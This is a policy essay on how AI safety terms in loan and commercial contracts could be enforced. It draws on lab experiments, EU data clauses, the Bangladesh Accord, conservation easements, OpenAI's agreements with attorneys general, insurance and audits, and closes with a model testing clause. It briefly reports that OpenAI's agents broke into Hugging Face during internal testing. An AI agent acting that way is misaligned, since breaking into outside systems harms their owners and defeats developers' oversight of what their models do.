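Jonathan Levin's 2003 model of relational contracts includes a similar limit on pay. A company can't credibly promise a bonus larger than the value to it of continuing the relationship, because it would do better to keep the money and lose the worker.

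### Repeated dealing in the laboratory

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) studied promises of this kind in an experiment with students in Zurich. In each session, seven students played firms and ten played workers for 15 rounds. A firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, up to 10. A worker who accepted could then supply any level of effort. The firm received ten points for each unit of effort and paid the wage, and higher effort cost the worker more points. At a wage of 40, the firm gained 30 points if the worker's effort was 7 and lost 30 if it was 1.

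Average effort was 6.9. If all the players had been selfish and had known this about each other, workers would have supplied the minimum effort in every round. They would have had no reason to work hard in the last round, so firms would have offered them little, and the same reasoning would have applied to each earlier round. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that about 62% of trades took place in relationships that lasted more than one round. Firms punished low effort by ending the relationship. Effort fell in the last few rounds, when workers had little future business to lose.

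The follow-up had ten firms and only seven workers, so workers were scarce. Average effort was 6.7 when players could recognise each other from round to round, and 4.9 when the researchers changed everyone's identification number each round so that nobody could build a relationship. When the researchers enforced the agreed effort themselves, more than 85% of trades were one-off deals, which suggests players formed relationships largely as a substitute for enforcement.

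The experiments are good evidence that repeated dealing can make people keep promises no court would enforce. But in the experiments, a worker's low effort cost the firm money, and the firm learned about it at the end of the round. A bank whose borrower skips a bioweapons test loses very little and may never find out. A closer test of safety terms would have the worker's effort benefit a stranger instead of the firm, and measure whether firms still dismissed workers who did too little.

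### Why a bank might not end the relationship

If the developer isn't sure that the bank would leave, it has less reason to run the test. Skipping the test would save $40 million but risk $90 million of future business, so the developer will run it only if it thinks the bank is at least 44% likely to leave.

Leaving would cost the bank money too. In the 2004 experiment, firms and workers shared the gains from trade equally. If the bank and the developer do the same, the bank also earns $10 million a year from the relationship. Suppose the developer releases one untested model a year. In the base example, each skipped test costs the bank $1 million in expected losses, so leaving would save the bank $1 million a year but lose it $10 million. The bank therefore stays, and a developer that foresees this skips the test.

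The same bank might well leave if the developer falsified its accounts, because it could lose far more than $10 million a year by lending to a company whose figures it couldn't trust. The relationship therefore enforces promises that matter to the bank much better than those that matter mainly to other people. Leaving is even more expensive once the bank has money tied up in the developer.

The bank could impose a milder punishment, such as a higher interest rate on the next loan. But an increase that covered the bank's own extra risk would cost the developer about $1 million a year, far too little to make a $40 million test worthwhile.

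### Why catastrophic risk makes this harder

Most of the companies Macaulay studied could test the goods they bought, so they soon found out about a bad delivery. An untested AI model might run for years without causing a disaster, partly because skipping the test in the base example raises the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. The bank might even take those years as a sign that the test was unnecessary.

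Slow discovery weakens the threat even if the bank is certain to leave once it finds out. If discovery takes eight years, the lost business is worth only about $39 million to the developer today, less than the $40 million it saves by skipping the test. If the bank is only 50% likely to leave, a two-year delay is enough to make skipping the test worthwhile.

A catastrophe might also end the relationship by itself, and a bank can't threaten to stop lending to a developer that has already gone bankrupt or been closed by the government. The developer would lose the relationship if skipping the test led to a catastrophe, but a 0.1% chance of losing $90 million is an expected loss of only $90,000.

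Future business is worth less to a developer if the relationship might end for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, such as a competitor's success or a disaster caused by another company's AI. If the developer puts that chance at 12% a year, its effective δ falls from 0.9 to about 0.79, and the future of the relationship is worth about $38 million. The developer then skips the test. Developers that expect a dangerous few years may therefore have less reason to keep their promises, at least if they care only about money.

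The customs of a business relationship mainly protect the people in it. Macaulay found that most businesspeople thought a company should honour its commitments and stand behind its products, and a banker with those values might insist on the safety test. But the people he interviewed also thought it decent to release a partner from an obligation that had become a burden. A bank that does this by letting a struggling developer skip a test puts other people at risk, whereas a paper company that lets a customer cancel an order bears the loss itself.

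Trust can also make a partner less watchful, as the IFC's confidence in its borrower did at Mundra.

Macneil thought that contracting parties could consider more than their own relationship. He included wider social values, such as human dignity, among the norms that govern contracts. A banker who took those values seriously could refuse to excuse a dangerous breach, but the public would then be relying on the banker's conscience.

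### How unlitigated terms can still matter

A safety term can be useful even if nobody would sue over it. In *Scaffolding*, Hadfield and Bozovic (2016) asked 30 California businesses how they managed an important outside relationship. Twelve small businesses that described themselves as not innovative, including a candy manufacturer and a shoe producer, gave much the same answers as Macaulay's manufacturers and rarely looked at their contracts.

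The other 18 companies, which had from ten to 75,000 employees, described relationships that helped them innovate, such as developing a new product with another company. They also avoided court, but they spent a lot of time writing contracts and often consulted them afterwards. An executive at a consumer electronics company said, "I cite contracts all the time," but added that neither side intended to use the contract in court.

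Hadfield and Bozovic attribute this to the lack of settled customs in new fields. Everyone in the clothing trade knows roughly when a customer may cancel an order. But if a supplier delivers a device that is twice as fast as planned and uses three times as much power, engineers may disagree about whether the supplier has kept its promise. A contract, read by lawyers trained in the same rules, gives both sides a shared way to decide whether there has been a breach. If there has, the injured company can stop doing business with the other or warn people about it. Hadfield and Bozovic compare the contract to scaffolding, which supports a building while people work on it.

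This is a strong argument for writing down AI safety terms, because the field has no settled customs. A bank and a developer may honestly disagree about whether a model needs more testing. If the covenant requires a report from Laboratory X before any release, they can at least agree on whether the developer has broken it.

Written terms can also prompt people to talk before a breach. An online collaboration company told Hadfield and Bozovic that when something unexpected came up, it and its partner would work out what seemed fair in light of the contract and add the answer as an attachment. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009), in *Contracting for Innovation*, describe companies that combine written terms with informal expectations so they can keep adjusting a joint project. A loan agreement could require the developer and the bank to meet whenever a model reached a certain test score, and the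 developer's staff would have to prepare an account of the risks beforehand.

A covenant can also help people inside the developer. Macaulay found that sales managers sometimes put a practice into a customer's contract so that their own engineering or finance departments couldn't resist it. A safety manager could similarly use a testing covenant when colleagues wanted to release a model early. The bank wouldn't have to do anything, as long as the company took its promises seriously.

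Breaking a clear promise might also hurt the developer more than the promise's subject would suggest, because counterparties may trust it less on other matters. One executive told Hadfield and Bozovic that a partner that didn't respect the contract wouldn't respect a nondisclosure agreement either. A bank might similarly suspect that a developer that secretly skipped a test was also hiding financial trouble. Suppose this suspicion made the bank think a default was two percentage points more likely each year, and a default would cost it $600 million. Its expected loss would rise by $12 million a year, enough to make it give up a relationship worth $10 million a year.

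This is the best reason to think a bank would punish a breach that mainly endangered other people. But it applies to a developer that secretly breaks its promise. A developer that openly asks for a waiver gives the bank little reason to doubt its honesty, and may get permission to skip the test.

The interviews also suggest that companies don't always discuss their duties openly. One respondent said a company wouldn't want its partner to know it was reviewing its obligations. A developer unsure whether a model needed a test might therefore ask its own lawyers and not tell the bank.

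The study has other limits. The researchers recruited some of the companies through personal contacts, didn't collect the contracts, and can't say how common the practice is. Most importantly for safety terms, the companies mainly described promises made for their own benefit, such as keeping a partner's technology secret. Scaffolding can help a bank recognise that the developer has broken a safety term, but the bank still needs a reason to respond.

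*Do Networks Govern Contracts?* reports that companies in highly innovative markets use formal contracts more as they become better connected, because the networks that spread news of bad behaviour also leak technical secrets. AI developers may worry about such leaks too. If so, many of their contracts will include strict confidentiality terms, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn about a breach.

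### When a relationship would protect outsiders

A business relationship could protect outsiders if breaches were easy to see, the partner could leave without losing much, and the partner's customers, staff or voters cared about breaches.

Suppose a hospital group pays for access to a developer's AI model under a contract worth $10 million a year to the developer. The developer has promised to publish Laboratory X's report before it releases any new model. It then announces a release without a report, and journalists notice the same day. The hospital group could switch to a competitor for $2 million and expects to lose $5 million in donations if it stays, so it would leave. The developer would lose $90 million in future business. A developer that foresees this loss would spend the $40 million that the test costs.

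The protection disappears if any of these facts changes. If the report is confidential, nobody outside notices that it is missing. If the hospital group has rebuilt its records system around the model and switching would cost $50 million, it keeps using the model. It also keeps using the model if its donors don't care about tests for bioweapons.

Donors may not care much about a missing laboratory report, because the subject is dull. The public criticism that led OpenAI to strengthen its military contract was about domestic surveillance, which is easier to understand and which many Americans could imagine happening to them. People may pay less attention to a small change in the risk of a catastrophe.

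The developer must also be unable to replace the partner easily. If other customers are waiting for access to the model, the developer can sell the hospital group's share to them and lose little. A cloud supplier's threat to leave is strongest when computing power is scarce, because the developer would then struggle to find another supplier.

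## Contract designs that give the right to someone who will use it

A counterparty that profits from a developer's business may never enforce a safety term, so drafters may want to give the right to enforce it to someone else. A good enforcer has both a reason and a legal right to act on a breach, can detect the breach, doesn't need the developer's money, and can't be paid to drop the term. The bank in the running example has the legal right but few of the other qualities.

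### Rights that EU law writes into data contracts

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. A German retailer can usually send its customers' records to a firm in India for processing if both companies sign standard contractual clauses that the European Commission drafted. The third clause of the current version, which dates from June 2021, lets the customers enforce most of the terms against either company, even though they didn't sign the contract. They can claim compensation, sue in the EU country where they live, and ask for a copy of the clauses.

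The companies can't bargain this right away, because the clauses justify a transfer only if the companies leave the wording unchanged. They must also choose the law of an EU country that recognises outsiders' rights. Ireland still had a strict privity rule, so it passed regulations in 2021 to let people rely on the clauses there.

Individuals seem to have rarely used the right. The best-known dispute about the clauses began when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish data protection regulator about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The regulator fined Facebook's parent, Meta, €1.2 billion in May 2023. One person rarely has much to gain from suing. In January 2025 an EU court awarded a German man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully sent his IP address to the United States. He had sued under data protection law, not a contract.

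Rights for outsiders may also make contracts more rigid, as Moszoro and Spiller warned. In their model, a court checks one clause at random. If one clause in ten is doubtful, a challenge succeeds 10% of the time, and adding ten harmless clauses cuts that to 5%. The European clauses don't seem to have caused a flood of suits, though, and a safety term that allows only a court order, without damages, would lead to even fewer. The more serious weakness is that people rarely learn of a breach and have little reason to sue. The European clauses partly address this by letting a nonprofit organisation represent people.

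### Unions as enforcers in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

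The workers who sued Wal-Mart lost partly because the company had never promised anyone that it would inspect its suppliers. Under the Accord, each brand promised the unions that it would help pay for independent inspections, make its suppliers carry out repairs, and stop buying from factories that refused. The 2018 version, which Parella quotes, also required brands to agree on commercial terms that made it "financially feasible for the factories to maintain safe workplaces." This requirement addressed the low prices that the Wal-Mart workers had blamed for their conditions.

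Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the matter to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

In 2016 the two federations brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had let suppliers miss repair deadlines and hadn't helped make the repairs affordable. The tribunal decided in 2017 that it could hear the claims, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers. The brands' names remain confidential, and the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the Accord.

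The Accord eventually reported that factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in their first inspections, although many finished late. It is hard to tell how much the unions' right to take brands to arbitration contributed, because a rival scheme run mainly by North American retailers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, reported a similar repair rate without unions as parties. Both schemes inspected factories and cut off those that refused to make repairs. The right to arbitration probably mattered most when a brand itself was reluctant to act. The public would likewise need someone to enforce an AI safety term when the company bound by it was reluctant to comply.

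An enforcer can lose its access. After a lawsuit by a factory owner and pressure from the Bangladeshi government, the Accord handed its inspections to a council that also includes factory owners in 2020. However, the brands' promises to the unions remained in force, and a new international agreement replaced the Accord in 2021.

The unions had members inside the factories who could see cracked walls and would die if the walls fell. The possible victims of a biological attack have no comparable organisation, so the parties to an AI contract would have to find or create one.

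### Land trusts and their backups

An American landowner can give up the right to build on a piece of land by granting a conservation easement to a public agency or a land trust, a charity that protects land. The land trust can inspect the land and sue the owner, or any later buyer, to enforce the easement. The trust makes no profit from keeping the land undeveloped, but that is its purpose. The Uniform Conservation Easement Act, a 1981 model law followed by many states, also lets the parties name a second charity or public body as a backup enforcer.

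A backup enforcer is useful because land trusts sometimes agree to weaken the easements they hold. In a 2008 Illinois case, a land trust had agreed to changes that let homeowners put part of a driveway on protected land. Neighbours sued under a state law that lets anyone with property within 500 feet enforce an easement, and an appeals court cancelled the changes.

Landowners who want a federal tax deduction for a conservation easement must make it permanent and choose a holder with the commitment and money to enforce it. If a court ends the easement, the holder must spend its share of any proceeds on conservation. Many land trusts also share the cost of lawsuits through Terrafirma, an insurer they own.

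A similar pool for AI contracts needn't cost much. If each contract has a 5% chance a year of a dispute that costs $5 million, the pool needs $250,000 a year per contract. That would add 0.025 percentage points to the interest rate on a $1 billion loan.

Permanent terms would work badly for AI, because a test for dangerous models may be obsolete in two years, while a ban on building in a wetland may still make sense in fifty. An AI term could expire after a few years, and the enforcer could have the power to approve a better test before then.

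### A supervisor who could stop a release

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the AI proposal closest to these arrangements: a contract that would put an independent team inside each leading developer, with an employee's access and the authority to stop certain actions. The team could block a very large training run, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. All the developers would pay into a common fund for these teams, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would have this access but no authority to stop these actions.

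Nobody has tried the scheme, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. They acknowledge that it could fail. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor could likewise become too close to the developer, because it would depend on the developer for information and on staff who might want jobs there. To reduce this dependence, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, a waiting period before staff can move between the two, and a record of every decision not to act. They accept that these rules would not eliminate it.

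A developer could also refuse to sign, or withdraw when a stop threatened years of work. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops take effect only once enough developers have signed. They also want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. These counterparties have good reasons to be passive later, but they would have to insist on supervision only once, when they sign. After that, the supervisor would decide whether to stop a release.

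### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California had a strong bargaining position in October 2025 because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. An attorney general also represents the public more directly than any lender does. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity."

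OpenAI accepted several safety duties in its signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The directors of its business may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security matters. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee keeps the power to halt releases, even those that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board but receives the same safety information as its directors. OpenAI must also continue to reduce risks "to teens and others."

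The attorney general's powers to enforce these duties are more limited. He can sue in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without his written consent. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter. He gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or to certain changes in the business's charter, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review those changes. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach and gives him no right to inspect a model, order a test or stop a release himself. OpenAI must tell him before it materially changes the committee's authority, but he has no express veto. The public has no say if he agrees to drop a duty.

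The central duty is also hard to enforce because it concerns directors' reasons. To prove a breach, the state would have to show that directors were thinking about profit when they made a safety decision, and meeting minutes seldom record that. A judge can much more easily tell whether Laboratory X has sent a report.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed OpenAI's plans, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But in a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and complained that OpenAI hadn't published what counts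 as a "safety and security" decision. It also criticised the overlap between the two boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, reports that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September as the required second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI about that and other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued the company on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times'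 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

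California could have brought those claims without the 2025 agreement, because they rest on general state law. The suit shows that an attorney general will act after a serious incident, but it is weak evidence that the contract helped.

California also has a financial interest in its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. In the agreement, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California. A future attorney general might hesitate to put that at risk. Bonta sued despite these interests, and Delaware has its own claim if California stops pursuing the matter, but a charity with the same right would be a useful backup to both states.

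### Making a waiver hard to hide or sell

A loan agreement could require the bank and the developer to publish any waiver some weeks before it takes effect.

US law has a similar rule for company codes of ethics. Enron's board set aside the company's conflict-of-interest rules so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress required listed companies to promptly disclose any waiver of their codes for senior financial officers. Regulators added that if an executive knows of a serious departure from the code and the company does nothing within a reasonable time, the company has granted an "implicit waiver" and must disclose it. A loan agreement could copy this rule by requiring a bank that knew of a skipped test and did nothing for ten days to say so publicly.

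Companies don't always obey such rules. Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller reported in 2010 that companies hardly ever disclosed a waiver, even when dealings with their own executives seemed to call for it. An independent enforcer that received the laboratory's reports directly would notice if one was missing, without the bank's help.

Publicity would stop a sale in the base example only if it cost the bank and the developer more than the $39 million they gain by dropping the test. Developers may object that disclosure would show attackers where a model is weak, but the notice could give the reason for the waiver and leave out the technical details.

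Requiring an outside body's consent to any waiver or amendment is a stronger barrier. That body could sell its consent for a share of the $39 million, as Davis warned about any single outsider. The contract can forbid the body from taking money or favours from either party, and if it is a charity, the attorney general can supervise it. The body might also block a sensible change, such as the urgent release of a corrected model, so the contract could let it approve an emergency release immediately and publish its reasons afterwards.

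The parties can also agree on a sum that the developer must pay if it breaks the term. If $60 million went to the bank, the bank would have a reason to sue, but it could also charge the developer more for agreeing not to. If the money went to a public safety fund, the bank could not charge more, but it would also have no extra reason to sue, so someone else, such as the independent enforcer, would need the right to collect the money.

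The rule against penalties limits the size of the agreed payment. American courts generally enforce such a payment only if it is reasonable in light of the loss that the parties expected or that the breach caused. In commercial contracts, California requires the party challenging the payment to prove that it is unreasonable, but a bank that expected to lose $1 million would still struggle to defend a charge of $60 million. Sending the money to charity may not help, because the developer still has to pay it.

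English courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, even though the operator had lost nothing. The court asked whether the charge was out of all proportion to the operator's legitimate interest in having drivers keep to the time limit. A body set up to protect the public could claim a much larger interest in a safety test than a bank could.

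The easiest payment to defend is $40 million, the cost of the skipped test, which the fund could spend on running the test late. But a developer that thinks it has an 80% chance of being caught expects to pay $32 million and save $40 million, so it skips the test. The fund therefore still needs to be able to get a court order, which the payment can support.

Lenders can avoid some of this difficulty by building the incentive into the price of the loan. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets a target, such as lower emissions. An AI loan could start at a high rate that falls once Laboratory X's report arrives. Courts are less likely to treat a price as a penalty. The extra interest should still go to the fund, so that the bank doesn't profit if the test isn't done.

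### Giving the counterparty more to lose

Parella would leave the right with the counterparty and change its incentives. She proposes that companies entering a contract must consider the interests of outsiders whom its performance could harm. She presents this as the ordinary duty of reasonable care, applied to contracting. The parties would first assess whom the contract might hurt. If the risk was serious and better drafting could reduce it, they would have to change the terms. If drafting couldn't reduce it enough, they would be expected to remove the dangerous obligation.

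To decide whether a bank had been careless, a court would compare the likelihood and severity of the harm with the cost of preventing it. In the base example, a testing covenant prevents $100 million of expected harm, while the test and its enforcement cost $45 million, so a bank that made the loan without a covenant would probably have broken the duty. But Parella is mainly concerned with how companies design contracts, and a court would have to go further to hold a bank liable for writing a good covenant and later waiving it.

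Lenders would pass the cost of liability on to borrowers. Suppose a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe remains after the test, and the bank could owe victims $20 billion. A bank that was liable regardless of fault would charge $20 million a year for that risk, or two percentage points on a $1 billion loan. Under Parella's rule, a bank that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing, so it would need to charge only for the chance that a court wrongly found it careless. Her rule also limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the contract careless.

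The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, takes almost the opposite approach in its model law, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The law would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they had been careless. Catastrophic harm would include an event that killed at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. Victims and attorneys general could sue. Customers and infrastructure providers would be exempt, and a developer couldn't use a contract to make them cover its liability.

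The exemption is fair to a small business that can't test or repair the model it uses, but it would give a cloud supplier no more reason than before to enforce a safety term. The law would work by making the developer bear more of the harm, so it would do little to restrain a start-up that couldn't pay.

### Insurance and outside audits

An insurer can require a safety test before it agrees to cover a developer, without having to sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers use audits and tests of AI systems to select and price risks, and that they demand technical investigations before settling large claims. It describes policies that pay out billions of dollars for AI losses as achievable by 2030. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market, and the contributors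 include employees of other insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even policies of that size would give insurers little reason to demand the bioweapons test. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $5 billion, a test that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves the insurer $5 million in expected claims. The insurer could pass that saving on as a discount, but the test would cost the developer $40 million. The saving would exceed the cost of the test only if the policy covered more than $40 billion.

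Insurers may also decline to cover the harm. Trout and colleagues report that exclusions for AI are spreading, and they advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as losses from a fault in a model that many customers use. For catastrophes, they suggest other arrangements, including government support and a mutual insurer for the leading developers. Each developer in the mutual would help pay for its rivals' disasters, so people with technical knowledge would have a reason to demand tests. But rivals might use those demands to slow each other down, or agree to keep the tests easy.

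Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes research which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they meet the legal minimum. But a 1957 US law caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. The cap makes insurance possible but leaves insurers and operators with no financial reason to prevent losses above it.

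Insurers and enforcers both need to know what happens inside the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check a company's safety claims using confidential records, staff interviews and access to its models. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The audits would cover models used only inside the company, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

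Auditors depend on whoever hires them. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Their paper defines four levels of assurance, and only the highest can rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, so an enforcer that relied on an audit today would still be trusting the developer to some extent.

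### How the designs compare

| Design | Reason to act | Right to act | Protection against sale of the term | Independence from the developer | Ability to see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for individuals | Weak | Yes | Strong if the law fixes the wording | Yes | Poor |
| Union or charity as enforcer | Strong | Yes | Good if it can't take payment | Good with pooled funding | Good with inspection rights |
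| Attorney general as a party | Fairly strong, but political | Yes | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Outside consent to changes | Depends on the body | To block changes only | Good | Depends on funding | Sees requests, not secret breaches |
| Public notice of waivers | Some, from publicity | None | Partial | No change | Partial |
| Breach payments to a fund | Helps pay for enforcement | None without an enforcer | Partial | Helps | No change |
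| Duty of care on counterparties | Strong, up to their assets | Victims can sue after harm | Partial | No change | Gives them a reason to look |
| Insurance conditions | Up to the policy limit | Refuse cover or a claim | Weak | Partial | Good with audits |
| Outside audit | Weak | None | None | Depends on who pays | Good, but deception is possible |

An independent charity with inspection rights comes closest to meeting all five needs, and most of the other designs are more useful as additions to it.

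Developers may refuse to sign such a contract. In the established examples, an outside pressure or incentive overcame that reluctance. Without the standard clauses, European companies can lose their legal basis for a data transfer. American landowners receive a tax deduction, clothing brands were under intense public pressure after Rana Plaza, and OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object. Governments could apply similar pressure when they buy AI systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits and explicit insurance for AI risks in these purchases, and governments could also require an independent enforcer.

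### The testing clause, redrafted

In the first version of the bank's clause, the developer promised only the bank that Laboratory X would test each new model. The version below gives an independent charity, the Enforcer, the right to enforce that promise.

> 1. The Borrower, and any company it controls, shall not release a new AI model until Laboratory X has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons and has sent its report to the Lender and the Enforcer. The Enforcer may name another laboratory if Laboratory X closes or a better test becomes available.
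>
> 2. The Borrower shall tell the Enforcer about each planned release 60 days in advance and give it the records it needs to check compliance.
>
> 3. The parties intend this clause to protect the public. The Enforcer may ask a court to prevent or halt any release that breaches this clause, whatever this agreement says elsewhere about outsiders. If the Enforcer knows of a breach and does not act within 14 days, the Attorney General of California may do so.
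>
> 4. This clause lasts for five years, even if the Borrower repays the loan. No waiver or amendment takes effect without the Enforcer's written consent. The Enforcer shall publish each request for consent 14 days before it decides. If a release would urgently correct a dangerous model already in use, the Enforcer may consent at once and publish its reasons within two days.
>
> 5. The Enforcer shall take no payment or other benefit from the Borrower or the Lender. A fund shared by many borrowers shall pay the Enforcer's costs, and the Borrower shall contribute $250,000 a year to the fund.
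>
> 6. If the Borrower releases a model in breach of this clause, it shall pay the fund the cost of the missing test. Nobody may claim other damages under this clause.

Suppose the bank and the developer sign this version on 1 March, delete it on 1 June and plan a release for 5 June, as they did under the earlier version. The deletion has no effect without the Enforcer's consent. The Enforcer has known about the release since early April, so it can ask for the laboratory's report and go to court in May if none arrives. The judge only has to decide whether the report exists. The fund pays the $5 million cost of the case.

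A developer could still release a model without warning. A court could order the developer to switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. The clause also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any release, so a separate term would have to cover internal testing.

The redraft costs the developer more than an ordinary covenant because the developer can no longer buy a waiver. Under the ordinary covenant, it could expect to pay the bank $20.5 million for one. Now it has to pay $40 million for the test and $250,000 to the fund, so it would want about $20 million in better terms before signing. The bank wouldn't offer that much, since the test is worth only $1 million to it and it would also lose the chance to sell a waiver. A government might, because if its own citizens bore more than about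 40% of the $100 million in expected harm, it could pay the developer's full costs under the clause and still gain.
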